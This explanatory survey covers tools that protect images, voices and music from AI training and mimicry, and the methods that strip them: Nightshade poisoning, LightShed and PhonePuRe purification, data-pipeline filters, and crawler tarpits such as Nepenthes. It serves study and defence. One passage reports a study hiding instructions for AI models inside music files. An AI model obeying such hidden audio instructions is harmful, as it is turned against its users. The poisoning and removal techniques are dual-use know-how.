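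A mimic who copies from a reference needs only one clean picture instead of about twenty, which removes an advantage that artists had over people hiding from face recognition. The mimic can also see at once whether a picture works and try another if it doesn't.

Some add-ons let an image generator follow a reference picture without being trained on it. Cloaks designed against fine-tuning were not made for this kind of copying. Anti-DreamBooth, for example, predicts how training will change the denoiser, but these add-ons copy a picture without that training. The model may also read the picture with a different encoder from the one the cloak is meant to mislead. *Adapter Shield* (2025) tested four anti-fine-tuning protections against such add-ons, and all four worked poorly, for art as well as for faces.

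Fine-tuning still had one advantage in 2025. Tang and colleagues, who developed StyleProtect, showed that a model fine-tuned on Monet's paintings reproduced his style more faithfully and consistently than an unchanged model given one painting as a reference. Their evidence was a set of example pictures from an older kind of model, and general image models have improved a great deal since.

A perturbation can even help the person who edits a picture. In *Is Perturbation-Based Image Protection Disruptive to Image Editing?*, Tang, Ayambem and colleagues (2025) asked Stable Diffusion 1.5 to change protected and unprotected pictures into other styles, and measured how well the results matched the written request. Edits of photos protected by PhotoGuard matched the request at least as well as edits of the unprotected photos in 68% or 78% of cases, depending on the measure. They argue that the model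 replaces the noisier parts of a picture with new content based on the request, so the noise added by a perturbation gives the request more influence.

For paintings protected by Glaze or Mist, the figure was only 54% to 57%. It would be about 50% if the cloak had no effect, so this is weak evidence that cloaking helps the copier. The test also involved requests to redo paintings in unrelated styles, which Glaze was never meant to prevent. An edit that follows such a request more closely may well keep less of the artist's own style.

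Grebe, Shakibania and colleagues (2026), in *VETO*, designed a perturbation for newer editing models, which break the reference picture and the unfinished new picture into small patches. While the model draws, each patch of the new picture gives more weight to some patches of the reference than to others, which is how it finds the eye or the sleeve that it needs. The researchers call these weights attention. VETO looks for the perturbation that maximises their entropy,

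H = −Σ A_ij log A_ij

where A_ij is the weight that patch i gives to patch j. Entropy is high when the weights are spread evenly, so the model draws a little on everything and can't pick out the right detail. VETO does the same for the weights that the reference patches give to the new picture.

In one test the editor had to place a person or object from the reference into a new scene. With the openly available model FLUX.2, human raters judged 89% of these edits successful without protection and 7% with VETO. With the model FIBO-Edit, the rate fell from 59% to 17%. Perturbations calculated for one version of FLUX.2 also worked on several variants of it. These tests measured whether the editor could reuse people and objects, so they only indirectly indicate how well VETO would protect an artist's style.

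Cropping or compressing the picture substantially weakened the protection. Grebe and colleagues made a sturdier version by calculating the perturbation over many cropped, resized and compressed copies. But after the kind of compression and resizing that social media sites apply, edits still succeeded 55% as often as they did on unprotected pictures. Purification weakened the protection even more.

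*PREEMPT* (2026) reached a more favourable conclusion. It tested several older protections, including AdvDM, Mist and PhotoGuard, and found that the ordinary processing pictures undergo when people share them generally doesn't defeat these protections. In its tests of single edits to a picture's style, similarity scores averaged 0.74 for unprotected pictures, 0.50 with Mist and 0.33 with AdvDM, where lower means better protection. The two studies probably disagree because they used different protections, strengths and editors. It also matters whether a picture merely passes through a website or someone deliberately tries to clean it.

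VETO is also limited for an artist worried about the next Ghibli-style craze, because its software needs access to the editing model's inner workings to calculate the perturbation. Developers of open models provide that access, but OpenAI doesn't for GPT-4o.

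## How developers detect and clean poisoned images, 2024 to 2026

A mimic with perhaps twenty pictures by one artist can keep cleaning each one until it looks right. Nightshade is aimed instead at companies that train base models on billions of pictures. Their staff can look at only a tiny sample, but they can discard most of the pictures and still train the model. Nightshade's value therefore depends on whether the poison survives routine dataset preparation and on how easily a developer could find it.

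### The defences tested in 2024

In the Nightshade paper, Shan and colleagues tested several defences against their own poison. They made 300 poison samples for each concept and assumed the developer knew how Nightshade works and had the model used to make the poison. They set each detector so that it also flagged 10% of clean pictures.

| Defence | Poison found | Fall in the attack's success rate |
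|---|---|---|
| Discard pairs with unusually high training error | 47% | under 5 points |
| Discard pairs whose caption and picture match poorly | 47% | under 4 points |
| Look for samples that would change the model in unusual ways | under 32% | not given |
| Recaption every picture | does not detect poison | under 6 points |

High training error is a poor signal of poisoning because ordinary web data contains many strange pictures and bad captions that also produce large errors. Caption matching found 89% of crudely mislabelled pairs, but the matching model still recognises a Nightshade picture of a dog as a dog. Shan and colleagues think this is because the matching model learns to recognise what a picture shows, while the image generator's encoder, which Nightshade's perturbation misleads, learns to preserve fine detail.

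Removing about half the poison made little difference because 159 of the 300 samples remained, and 100 are usually enough in runs of that size. If the attacker had started with 100, only 53 would have remained. That would have weakened the attack, but Nightshade succeeded 70% to 80% of the time with 50 samples.

The team also considered looking for sudden increases in how often each concept appears, but this didn't work well either. The frequency of about a fifth of the concepts differed by more than 30% between two random samples of 500,000 pairs from LAION-5B. Adding 300 poison samples usually changed a concept's frequency by less than that.

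Recaptioning replaces the text found with a scraped picture with a description that another model writes. This corrects false captions, but Nightshade's captions are already accurate. The captioning model BLIP usually described a poisoned picture of a dog as "dog", so the word stayed attached to the features of a cat. A captioner that describes pictures more as people would is no better as a defence, because recaptioning would work better if the perturbation affected the captioner too. The captioner would then write "cat", the caption would match the features, and the picture would do little harm.

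### One picture in a 2026 pipeline

Suppose a painter runs a digital painting of a dog through Nightshade and posts it at 1,600 by 1,200 pixels, with "dog" as the alt-text. *Mage-Flow* (2026), a report on an image model from Microsoft, is one of the most detailed public accounts of what might happen to it next. The team collected about 10 billion image-text pairs from open datasets and kept 1.3 billion. Because the team did not crawl the web itself, the painting would first have to be in one of those datasets.

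Software discards broken, tiny or oddly shaped files, then scores each remaining picture for sharpness, brightness, visible text, watermarks and general attractiveness. The poisoned painting should pass, because these filters look for faults that a person would notice. *HiDream-O1-Image* (2026), a report from the company HiDream.ai, adds a test that temporarily saves each picture as a JPEG and measures how many bytes it needs per pixel. The company discards pictures that need unusually few bytes, a sign of heavy compression or missing detail. The painting should pass this test too, because a perturbation adds detail. The detectors for blur and severe compression in *From Corpora to Co-Evolving Capabilities* (2026) also look for the wrong kind of fault to catch Nightshade.

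A visible watermark is much more likely to get the painting thrown out. Microsoft's team required a watermark score below 0.5 for the first stage of training and below 0.05 for the last. HiDream.ai removes pictures with conspicuous watermarks, and the pipeline in *Kandinsky 5.0* (2025) uses two models to detect watermarks.

Deduplication removes repeated pictures. Microsoft's team and HiDream.ai both use SSCD, a model that recognises copies even after cropping, resizing or light editing. This step removed about 20% of HiDream.ai's candidates. A painting that appears nowhere else will pass. Microsoft's team also keeps an index of the pictures it has accepted and rejects copies that turn up later in other datasets. If an old, clean version of a painting is already in the index, the team rejects the poisoned one as a copy, so an artist who replaces old uploads with poisoned versions may achieve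 nothing. If both versions are in the same dataset, the team keeps the higher-quality one, which could be either.

Some developers then check whether the picture matches its caption. *Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026), a survey of recent technical reports, describes this step in the pipeline for Alibaba's model Qwen-Image. *Qwen-Image Technical Report* (2025) lists seven filtering stages in total. Going by the 2024 tests, the painting has a roughly even chance of passing if the developer accepts losing 10% of its clean pictures, and a better chance if the filter is less strict.

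Recaptioning is now common. Microsoft's team has a large model, Qwen3-VL, write several descriptions of each picture, from a short phrase to an account of its style, lighting and atmosphere. The open dataset *MONET* (2026) keeps the original text alongside new captions written by four models. The poison should survive recaptioning but may become weaker. Nightshade uses captions that focus on a single word, such as "dog", while a long description might also mention the beach and the evening light, which spreads the picture's influence over more words. The artist also loses control of the caption, although HiDream.ai's captioner receives any tags and source descriptions that came with the picture, so the word "dog" might still reach it.

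Resizing could do more damage to the perturbation. Microsoft's team trained its model first on 1.2 billion pictures at 256 by 256 pixels, then on 600 million at about 512 by 512 and 300 million at about 1,024 by 1,024, keeping each picture's proportions in the last two stages. At 256 by 256, each pixel blends about 22 pixels of the original painting, so much of the fine perturbation averages out. Each pixel blends about seven at the second size and fewer than two at the third, where most of the perturbation should survive. The poison may therefore have little effect at first and more later, if the painting passes the stricter filters for the later stages. Skilled work is more likely to pass, since the minimum score for attractiveness also rises.

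### New encoders, or none

After these steps, the painting may still be in the dataset with an accurate caption, but its perturbation has to mislead whichever encoder the developer uses. Microsoft's encoder reduces a picture to a sixteenth of its height and width and stores 128 numbers at each position, while Stable Diffusion's first encoder reduced it to an eighth and stored four. The images in MONET come with features from a third encoder.

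Microsoft's team trained its encoder from scratch but made its features compatible with those of the openly available model FLUX.2, so that developers can swap one encoder for the other. This might help an attacker, who could use FLUX.2's encoder to calculate which features to aim for. But two encoders that produce similar features for ordinary pictures may still produce different features for a perturbed one.

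Most of the evidence on whether poison transfers between models is older. In the Nightshade paper it usually did, but all the models dated from 2023 or earlier. Later fine-tuning tests on Stable Diffusion 3.5 show that the method can work on a newer model, but they don't establish that an artist's existing poisoned pictures, made with an old encoder, would work on one.

HiDream-O1-Image has no separate encoder of the kind Nightshade targets. During training, the model receives small image patches with noise added and has to predict the clean patches. For the poisoned painting, it therefore learns to predict the painting's own pixels, which show a dog with faint marks. In theory, the model should learn to draw dogs, perhaps with faint marks, and not cats. HiDream.ai has built a version with more than 200 billion parameters this way, so the approach is not limited to small experiments.

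However, DeepFloyd also works directly on pixels, and in the Nightshade tests, poison made with SDXL succeeded on it 90% of the time. The lack of an encoder may therefore protect a model less than the theory suggests. Neither Microsoft's report nor HiDream.ai's includes a test with poisoned pictures that could settle this.

Developers have said little publicly about poisoned images. Shan and colleagues told Google, Meta, Stability AI and OpenAI about Nightshade before publishing the paper. Microsoft's team and HiDream.ai list their filters, and neither includes one for adversarial perturbations. They may not have had a problem with poisoned images, or they may prefer not to tell attackers what they check. OpenAI's announced response to artists concerns user requests, not training data. After the Studio Ghibli craze of 2025, it said it would block some requests for the styles of living artists,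 according to the University of Cambridge.

### LightShed

In *LightShed*, Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues (2025) built the filter that these pipelines lack. Because anyone can download Nightshade, they could run it on clean pictures to make as many pairs of clean and poisoned images as they needed. Subtracting the clean image from the poisoned one gives the exact perturbation, so a network can learn from the pairs to recognize these perturbations.

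LightShed uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then rebuilds something from the compressed form. Most autoencoders rebuild the whole picture. This one learns to ignore the dog and rebuild only the perturbation, which gives an estimate δ̂. As *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* explains, the software then calculates the entropy of that estimate,

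H(δ̂) = −Σ p_k log p_k

where p_k is the share of the estimate's values that equal k. If the picture is clean, the estimate should be almost blank. Nearly all its values are then the same and the entropy is close to zero. If the picture carries a perturbation, the values vary more and the entropy rises. Above a set threshold, the software flags the picture and subtracts the estimate:

x_clean = x − δ̂

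In tests, LightShed flagged 99.98% of Nightshade pictures and no clean ones. The 2024 defences did far worse because they relied on general signs of bad data, whereas LightShed was trained on Nightshade's own output. Shan and colleagues had anticipated this approach, suggesting that a developer might build a matching model adapted to their poison, but they left it for later work.

Foerster and colleagues also report that LightShed works against Glaze and that a single model can recognise perturbations made by different methods. A developer might therefore not need a separate detector for every tool. A new tool that leaves a very different pattern could get past the detector, at least until the developer downloads that tool and trains on its output.

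Detecting a perturbation is easier than removing it cleanly. Pleimling and colleagues tested a version of LightShed that its makers had trained for Mist. In more than 85% of pairs, participants preferred images from a model trained on pictures that had never carried Mist to images from a model trained on the cleaned pictures. Training on pictures that still carried Mist had not given significantly worse results than training on clean ones, so LightShed's cleaning may have caused more damage than Mist itself. This small study doesn't show how well LightShed cleans Nightshade pictures, but Foerster and colleagues say it cleans them effectively.

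The LightShed team shares its code only on request and for research, according to its project page. This won't hold back a large company for long, because the method is public and Nightshade is free. Phillip Rieger, one of the researchers, told Fast Company Middle East that the team had warned the makers of the protection tools and wanted artists not to trust such tools blindly (*Can artists really stop AI from stealing their work?*).

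### Why the pattern is so regular

*Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* looked more closely at what LightShed detects. The researchers used four versions of each of nine pictures in different styles: clean, with Glaze, with Nightshade, and with Nightshade followed by Glaze. They ran all 36 through LightShed and recorded how its internal layers responded.

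The versions of a picture stayed close together in LightShed's feature space, with smaller differences depending on the tool. The perturbations followed the picture's content rather than being scattered like random noise, and they were strongest along the directions of its main lines and textures. Using both tools, as some artists do for extra safety, made a picture easier for LightShed to detect. This result comes from only nine pictures and doesn't cover other detectors.

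Nightshade's makers made its samples consistent to strengthen their combined effect, but that consistency probably also makes it easier for a detector to learn to recognise them. *TraceGuard* (2026) similarly looks for groups of image-text pairs that share a pattern and could jointly influence training. It doesn't need an estimate of how much poison there is, and it suppressed a range of attacks in tests of 19 set-ups. However, it also discarded good pictures when the dataset contained no poison, and its results depend on the encoder it uses.

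More random perturbations would be harder to learn, but the LightShed researchers told Fast Company Middle East that this randomness might also make the picture unrecognisable to people. Another approach is to change what the picture visibly shows. *Silent Branding Attack* (2025) blends a logo naturally into pictures, and models trained on them start adding it even when the prompt doesn't mention it. People rarely noticed the logos, GPT-4o rejected the altered pictures only about as often as the originals, and caption matching didn't catch them. A visible logo should also survive a change of encoder better than a faint perturbation, but few illustrators would want one in their work.

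### False alarms in a billion pictures

A detector that makes no mistakes in a test may still make some on a much larger dataset. If it raised no false alarms on 5,000 clean pictures, its true rate of false alarms could still be as high as about 0.06%, at 95% confidence. The table applies that rate to a hypothetical dataset of a billion pictures, one million of them poisoned with Nightshade.

| Detector | Poison removed | Poison left | Clean pictures discarded |
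|---|---|---|---|
| Caption matching, as tested in 2024 | 470,000 | 530,000 | 99.9 million |
| LightShed with no false alarms | 999,800 | 200 | 0 |
| LightShed with 0.06% false alarms | 999,800 | 200 | about 600,000 |

In the last row, more than a third of the discarded pictures are clean. If only 10,000 of the billion pictures were poisoned, about 98% of the discarded ones would be clean, but the developer would still lose just 0.06% of its clean data. By comparison, Microsoft's team discarded 87% of its pairs for reasons other than poisoning.

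The loss matters more if the false alarms are concentrated in one kind of picture. If the detector flags heavy brushwork as a perturbation, the training data could lose many of its oil paintings. Shan and colleagues raise a similar concern about discarding pairs with high training error, because unusual pictures help a model with unusual requests. A developer can check a sample of the flagged pictures for such a bias and add more pictures of the affected kind. Microsoft's team already adds pictures of subjects that are rare in its data.

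Shan and colleagues also point out that any detector has to process millions or billions of images. This is less of an obstacle now that developers run large captioning models over their data. Microsoft's team, for example, captions every image it keeps with a 32-billion-parameter model. Checking those images with a much smaller network as well would probably add little to the cost.

A good detector greatly increases the number of poisoned images an attack needs. At the 2% rate from the Nightshade paper, corrupting "dragon" in a dataset of a billion pairs takes about 21,000 poisoned images. If caption matching removed 47% of them, attackers would need about 40,000. If LightShed removed 99.98%, they would need more than 100 million, around a hundred times the number of dragon pictures in the dataset.

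### Does detected poison still keep a picture out?

The Nightshade team argued that poison would still work as a "do-not-train" mark even if developers detected it. But LightShed can also clean the images, so the mark works only if developers choose to discard them rather than clean and use them.

For a base model, discarding poisoned pictures is probably the sensible choice. In the example above, they make up 0.1% of the dataset, so cleaning them would add very little, and any leftover perturbation or damage from the cleaning could end up in the model. A developer who badly needs good pictures in a rare style has more reason to clean them, as does a mimic with only twenty pictures. The mark is therefore least reliable when someone wants a particular artist's work.

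The argument also leaves out the case where the poison goes unnoticed and has no effect. A developer with no detector may shrink the painting enough that the perturbation fades, or use an encoder that the perturbation doesn't affect. The model then trains on the painting as it would on any other picture, and the painter has no way of knowing. Given the pipelines developers have described, this may well be the most common outcome.

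Cruder measures affect these pipelines more predictably. A prominent watermark can get a picture rejected. A copy of 900 by 600 pixels is too small for the later stages of Microsoft's training, although it could still enter the first two. But clients also see the watermark and the low resolution.

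## Protection for music, voices and video, 2023 to 2026

Musicians and voice actors also have to publish their work to find an audience or clients. Researchers have designed perturbations to protect speech since at least 2021, and later tools extended the idea to music. Several of these tools rely on auditory masking, in which a loud sound hides quieter ones close to it in pitch and time, as when a cymbal crash covers a faint hiss.

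Xu (2026), in *Silence-the-Mimic*, uses masking as a strict limit. The software converts a recording into a spectrogram, a grid that shows how strong each frequency is at each moment. A model of human hearing then estimates a threshold M for every cell, below which a listener wouldn't notice a sound. If S is the original level in a cell and S′ the protected level, the software enforces

S′ ≤ M where S < M, and |S′ − S| ≤ c elsewhere

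It can therefore fill the inaudible cells up to the threshold, but may change the audible ones only by a small tolerance c.

Lossy compression relies on the same limits of hearing. Formats such as MP3 save space by discarding detail that listeners wouldn't notice, which is where the perturbation is. *Codec-Robust Attacks on Audio LLMs* (2026) hid instructions for AI models in music. Perturbations calculated without accounting for compression worked every time on the original files but never after compression with the Opus format at 32 kilobits per second or less. Perturbations designed to withstand compression still worked up to 60% of the time. Hidden instructions are probably more fragile than cloaks, because they have to produce exact words, while a cloak only has to make a voice seem like someone else's.

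Music generators often compress recordings a second time, using an encoder that turns sound into tokens. In *Watermarking Training Data of Music Generation Models* (2024), a detector was right only 57% of the time after inaudible watermarks passed through the encoder of the generator MusicGen. Applying the watermark 50 times raised accuracy to 89% but made the watermark easier to hear. *MusicMark* (2026) also found that this kind of encoding was the hardest test for watermarks added to finished music. A cloak calculated against the right encoder should do better than a watermark, but musicians don't know which encoder a company will use. Remixing alters the sound further, and a newly performed cover version contains none of the original perturbation.

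### AntiFake and the cloned voice

A music generator is trained on a large catalogue, of which one musician's album is a tiny part. A modern voice cloner, however, needs no training on the person it imitates. Its speaker encoder turns a short reference recording into numbers that describe the voice. Jin, Liao and colleagues (2026) found in *RVCBench* that longer references improved the clones up to about 8 to 12 seconds, with little gain after that, so one old, unprotected interview may be enough to clone a voice.

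Yu, Zhai and Zhang (2023) presented AntiFake, a tool that adds a perturbation to recordings so that a speaker encoder places the voice far from the real speaker's. They were mainly concerned with fraud, such as a 2019 call in which a fraudster used a clone of a boss's voice to obtain $243,000, but a voice actor could use the tool in the same way. Since nobody knows which voice-cloning system an imitator will use, AntiFake calculates the perturbation against four encoders at once.

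Many cloners split a recording into segments and combine the results. If the software simply pushed the combined result, segments that had already moved far could hide others that had barely moved. AntiFake therefore gives segment i a weight proportional to

1 / (dᵢ + ε)

where dᵢ is how far its features have moved and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The search then concentrates on the segments that still sound most like the speaker to the encoder. People also rate how different candidate voices sound, because encoders don't always judge voices as listeners do.

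Yu and colleagues used five cloners to generate 60,000 clips of cloned speech from recordings of 100 speakers. They kept 600 that sounded like the original speaker and fooled a speaker verification system, the kind banks use to recognise customers. When they cloaked the recordings with AntiFake, at least 98.5% of the clones failed verification. Four of the cloners had encoders that overlapped with AntiFake's, so the result for the fifth, the commercial service ElevenLabs, is more informative. The protection rate against ElevenLabs was 97.7% when AntiFake used all four of its encoders, but at most 16.8% when it used only one.

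Twenty-four people who tried the tool rated the cloaked speech 3.54 out of 5 for quality and transcribed all of it correctly. Processing a clip of a few seconds took over three minutes on a powerful graphics card.

Xu later repeated the ElevenLabs test. The verification systems rejected 81.8% of clones made from recordings protected with AntiFake, so the protection still worked, but those recordings scored only 2.30 out of 5 on an automatic measure of quality. Yu and colleagues had treated 3 as the threshold for fairly good speech. Recordings protected with Xu's own method scored 3.37, and the systems rejected 71.5% of the clones made from them.

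Yu and colleagues also tested whether their cloaks could be removed. Rounding the sound to 8 bits, lowering the sampling rate and rebuilding the recording from a spectrogram left most of the protection in place. Filtering out high and low frequencies weakened it more, but the resulting clones sounded blurred and none passed verification. They warned that better removal methods might appear.

### Cleaning a voice with its own words

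Fan, Chen and colleagues presented a purifier called PhonePuRe in *De-AntiFake* (2025). Its first step adds noise to the cloaked recording and uses a diffusion model, the same general kind of model as an image generator, to remove the noise along with much of the cloak. This step alone leaves the speech muffled and makes different speakers harder to tell apart.

The next step restores the voice using a transcript. A program works out when each phoneme, or unit of speech sound, occurs and looks up its average spectrogram. A second diffusion model uses these averages as a guide to rebuild the lost detail. This works because a cloak changes who seems to be speaking but hardly affects the words. The attacker trains the second model on ordinary recordings and versions of them that have gone through the first step, and so needs no examples from the protection tool.

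Fan and colleagues tested six openly available voice cloners on speech by 25 people. Every clone in the test had passed at least one of two verification systems when the recording was unprotected. The table shows the percentage that passed each system after protection and cleaning. WaveGuard uses simple sound processing, and AudioPure is an earlier purifier that uses a diffusion model.

| Protection | No cleaning | WaveGuard | AudioPure | PhonePuRe |
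|---|---|---|---|---|
| AntiFake | 15% / 16% | 16% / 11% | 40% / 45% | 66% / 76% |
| AttackVC | 11% / 11% | 32% / 22% | 73% / 78% | 75% / 86% |
| VoiceGuard | 4% / 4% | 26% / 13% | 66% / 71% | 72% / 83% |

Simple processing did not help against AntiFake, as its makers had reported. But on two cloners it had not been prepared for, AntiFake was weaker than they had found, and 33% to 46% of clones passed without any cleaning.

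Twenty listeners made 800 comparisons and found that cleaning with PhonePuRe made the clones sound more like the real speaker. Fan and colleagues also gave the protector full access to the purifier, so the search for a cloak could take the purifier into account. In that test, with AttackVC and one cloner, more than 80% of the clones still passed one of the verification systems.

Similarly, *TTS-Guard* (2026), a study on proving who owns a speech model, found that the purifier cut AntiFake's protection rate from 97% to 41%.

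As with pictures, a strong result for protecting voices in 2023 was followed by a removal method less than two years later. The method is not quite as easy to use as noisy upscaling, because the attacker has to run two models and supply a transcript, and it fails on some clips. But Fan and colleagues released their code, and someone with several recordings of a speaker can keep trying until one works.

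### Newer cloaks for voices

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) designed *SafeSpeech*, a perturbation meant to work on many voice cloners and to withstand training methods that resist earlier perturbations. Jin and colleagues tested it and several rivals on 18 open cloners. SafeSpeech and a variant of it were the most disruptive on most of the cloners. Cleaning the recordings with DEMUCS, a widely used noise remover, restored little of the clones' quality.

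This is better news for speakers, but it doesn't refute the findings of De-AntiFake. DEMUCS is a general tool, and simple cleaning had also failed against AntiFake before a purpose-built purifier, PhonePuRe, succeeded. The evidence for Xu's method has the same gap. At least 91% of clones from one model still failed verification after four kinds of simple processing, but Xu did not test the method against PhonePuRe.

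*Preemptive defense against re-identification attacks on voice anonymization via adversarial perturbation* (2026) studied a related problem, in which an attacker tries to identify people whose voices have been disguised by software. Here too, most purifiers weakened the perturbations, but they also distorted the speech, which made the attack less effective and more expensive.

*SceneGuard* (2025) argues that inaudible perturbations are too fragile, and instead adds audible background noise that suits the scene. A podcaster might accept café sounds behind an interview, but a singer or audiobook narrator probably wouldn't.

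### HarmonyCloak and the training of music generators

Ning Zhang, one of AntiFake's developers, suggested in WashU Engineering's *Defending your voice against deepfakes* that the tool could be extended to music. But a cloak that misleads a speaker encoder has no obvious effect on a generator that learns melody, rhythm and instruments from millions of tracks.

HarmonyCloak, from the University of Tennessee, Knoxville and Lehigh University, was designed for that kind of training. It adapts the idea behind *Unlearnable Examples*, which used noise to leave a model little to learn from a picture. A generator of this kind learns by predicting each moment of a piece from the moments before it. *A Survey on Unlearnable Data* (2025) gives the quantity that HarmonyCloak makes as small as possible as

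−log ∏ₜ f_θ(xₜ | xₜ₋₁ + δₜ₋₁, …, xₜ₋ₚ + δₜ₋ₚ), with ‖δ‖ < ε

where xₜ is the music at time t, δ the added noise, ε the limit on its size, p the number of earlier moments the model uses, and f_θ the probability that the model gives to what actually comes next. With the noise, the model predicts the piece almost perfectly from the start, so training hardly changes it. According to New Atlas, the software fits the noise to each piece so that it blends in.

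The developers tested HarmonyCloak on three music generators and with 31 listeners. If it works on a commercial system, the generator learns little from the cloaked album but is otherwise unaffected. This suits a musician who only wants to stay out of the training data. HarmonyCloak would put less pressure on a company than Nightshade, because the company could still use the rest of the catalogue.

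The musician Benn Jordan brought HarmonyCloak to a much larger audience in a 2025 video, in which he said he had "entirely stopped releasing" his music. Wieduwilt writes in *How adversarial attacks in audio files give musicians new power* that Jordan reported that measures of learning stayed flat when a model trained on HarmonyCloak files. Jordan also demonstrated his own method, Poisonify, which adds noise that makes software misidentify the instruments in a recording.

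If a developer uses such software to caption scraped songs, Poisonify could cause a piano piece to enter the training data with a caption about drums. This is roughly the reverse of Nightshade, where the caption stays correct and the picture's features are wrong. A false caption is in principle easier to catch, by checking whether it fits the sound, though this would work less well if Jordan's noise also misled the software doing the check.

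CDM's *Benn Jordan’s AI poison pill and the weird world of adversarial noise* described Poisonify as "not ready for prime time yet". Jordan's video shows that the effect is possible, but a demonstration can't establish how often it works, how many poisoned songs it would take to affect a generator, or whether the noise survives a streaming service's compression.

Companies have begun to offer protection. HarmonyCloak's lead developer, Jian Liu, founded ArtyShield, which offers MusicShield for music and VoiceShield for vocals, according to UT Research Foundation. Another service, Poison Pill, told MusicRadar it wants to protect 20% of independent music to get AI firms to negotiate licensing deals, which some major record labels already have.

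No independent researchers appear to have tested HarmonyCloak, Poisonify or these services against the training of a commercial generator such as Suno or Udio. Outsiders can't easily run such a test because they don't control what the company trains on. No one seems to have published a method for removing HarmonyCloak's protection like the one De-AntiFake uses against AntiFake. But few people have tested HarmonyCloak in public, so the lack of a published removal method is only weak evidence that its protection would survive one.

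### A blur that stands in for the label

Gokul and Dubnov (2024) tried a simpler way to make recordings useless for training. Their method, PosCUDA, slightly blurs one short patch of each recording. A secret key sets the position and type of blur for each category, so all recordings of the word "yes" might have the same blur in the same place. A model trained on these recordings learns to recognise the blur instead of the word, so it fails on unaltered recordings.

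On a set of one-second spoken commands, a faint blur reduced the accuracy of one common type of network from 90.5% to 7.1%. The accuracy of a transformer, the design behind most current language models, fell only from 66.8% to 60.8% with the same blur, and to 32.3% with a stronger one. Sound quality showed almost no change on an automatic measure, but Gokul and Dubnov reported no listening or compression tests.

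These models classified single spoken words and digits rather than generating music, and every recording in the training set contained the blur. Gokul and Dubnov acknowledge that the method is poorly suited to long pieces of music, because a trainer could cut out the blurred part and use the rest.

### Why video frames give the cloak away

A mimic can also fine-tune an image model on frames from an animation or game trailer. A five-minute video at 60 frames per second contains 18,000 frames. Passananti, Wu and colleagues, who worked in the same Chicago group as the Glaze team, tested protecting each frame separately with Glaze, Mist or Anti-DreamBooth (*Disrupting Style Mimicry Attacks on Video Imagery*, 2024).

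Neighbouring frames may be almost identical, but the tools include some randomness, so each frame gets a different perturbation. If the mimic averages five such frames, the picture stays much the same while the perturbations partly cancel out. To avoid blurring moving objects, the mimic averages only the pixels that differ slightly between frames.

The people surveyed judged frame-by-frame protection successful 64.3% of the time. Averaging reduced this to 23.8%, not far above the 17.7% for unprotected video. Averaging didn't have to remove the whole cloak to weaken the protection. With Mist, it reduced the distance between the protected and original features by only about 30%, yet the success rate fell from 62.9% to 25.3%.

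Their remedy, Gimbal, divides a video into scenes of similar frames. For each scene, it averages the frames, repaints the result in another style, and uses that as the target for every frame. It starts each new frame with the previous frame's perturbation and reuses it unchanged if it still works. This makes neighbouring perturbations so similar that averaging no longer removes them, and protection returned to 64.5%.

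Gimbal also saves time and reduces flicker. Protecting each frame separately, at a minute and a half per frame, would take 45 hours for one minute of video at 30 frames per second, and the changes in perturbation between frames would be visible during playback. But Gimbal only removes the extra weakness that comes from having many similar frames. A mimic can still save one frame and clean it as a single picture, for example with noisy upscaling.

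## Tarpits and mazes for AI crawlers, from 2025

Cloaks protect individual files, but every page a crawler downloads also uses the website owner's server and bandwidth, whatever a developer later does with the content. Since January 2025, some owners have responded with tarpits, which are sets of endless, slow or meaningless pages that waste a crawler's time.

### What crawlers cost a website

The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, reported that the bandwidth used to download its pictures and videos had grown by 50% since January 2024, largely because programs were collecting pictures for AI models (Mueller, Danis and Lavagetto, 2025, *How crawlers impact the operations of the Wikimedia projects*). Crawlers are also expensive to serve because they read everything, including articles that people rarely open. Wikimedia keeps copies of popular articles in data centres near its readers,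 but has to fetch an article that nobody has opened for a while from a core data centre, which costs more. As a result, bots made up about 35% of page views but at least 65% of the most expensive traffic.

A Wikipedia editor replied that the foundation was partly to blame because for over a decade it had not offered its media files as a bulk download. Mueller answered that crawlers also scrape content that Wikimedia does offer in bulk.

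Small sites have less capacity to spare. PatronView's *99% of My Website Traffic Is Bots* (2026) describes a 1.5-million-page database of charity donors where bots loaded 214 pages for every page loaded by a person. On one day, Chinese bots sent 3.6 million requests, or about 42 a second. Amazon's AI search crawler read 117,000 pages a day, enough to cover the site in two weeks, and had never sent the owner a visitor.

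Compliance with robots.txt is voluntary, and *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives* (2025) points out that site owners must also keep track of the names of all the crawlers they want to exclude. A crawler's purpose is also hard to determine. Liu and colleagues note that OpenAI runs separate crawlers for collecting training data, for its search engine, and for fetching pages when a ChatGPT user needs them. An owner can't check whether pages collected for search are also used for training.

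Blocking crawlers can make them harder to spot. Gergely Nagy, a programmer who hosts his own websites, said on the podcast Open Source Security (2026) that when he answered crawlers with error messages, some came back under more names and better disguised. He said they behaved a little better when he sent them junk pages that loaded normally.

### How a trap works

An illustrator can add a trap to her website by putting a link to it on her home page and hiding the link with a line of CSS. Visitors don't see the link, but a crawler finds it in the page's code and adds the address to its queue. She also lists the address as off limits in robots.txt, so crawlers that obey the file never enter the trap.

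When a crawler requests an address in a tarpit or maze, a program generates a page on the spot, without needing to store it, and includes links to more addresses of the same kind. If every page has five new links, a crawler that follows them all will have nearly ten million addresses to visit at the tenth level. *Feeding the Crawlers* (Silvers, 2026) describes a decoy site that uses the words and numbers in each address to seed a random number generator, which then picks the page's content from prepared lists. The same address always produces the same page, so the site looks like an ordinary archive, although it has tens of billions of possible addresses.

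The filler text often comes from a Markov chain, a very simple model of which word tends to follow which. The program reads some books and counts pairs of words. The chance that it will write word w after word v is

P(w | v) = n(v, w) / n(v)

where n(v) is how often v appears in the books with a word after it, and n(v, w) is how often that word is w. If "the" appears 1,000 times and "table" follows it 20 times, the program writes "table" after "the" 2% of the time. Each word fits the one before it, but nothing ties the sentence together. One of Nagy's pages, for example, contained the words "guard would suddenly appear from round the table". This takes far less computing power than running a language model.

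Some traps also send each page very slowly, a few bytes at a time, to keep the crawler waiting.

### Nepenthes and Iocaine

In January 2025, a programmer who goes by Aaron B released Nepenthes, a program named after a carnivorous pitcher plant. It combines Markov text, endless links and slow delivery. According to 404 Media's *Developer Creates Infinite Maze That Traps AI Training Bots*, Aaron B suggested that site owners could use it defensively, surrounding their real pages with so many false ones that a crawler is unlikely to reach the real ones. Anyone with computing power to spare could use it offensively, to make AI companies collect as much rubbish as possible. Aaron B called the program "deliberately malicious" and said it was partly an artwork, made out of anger at how the internet was changing.

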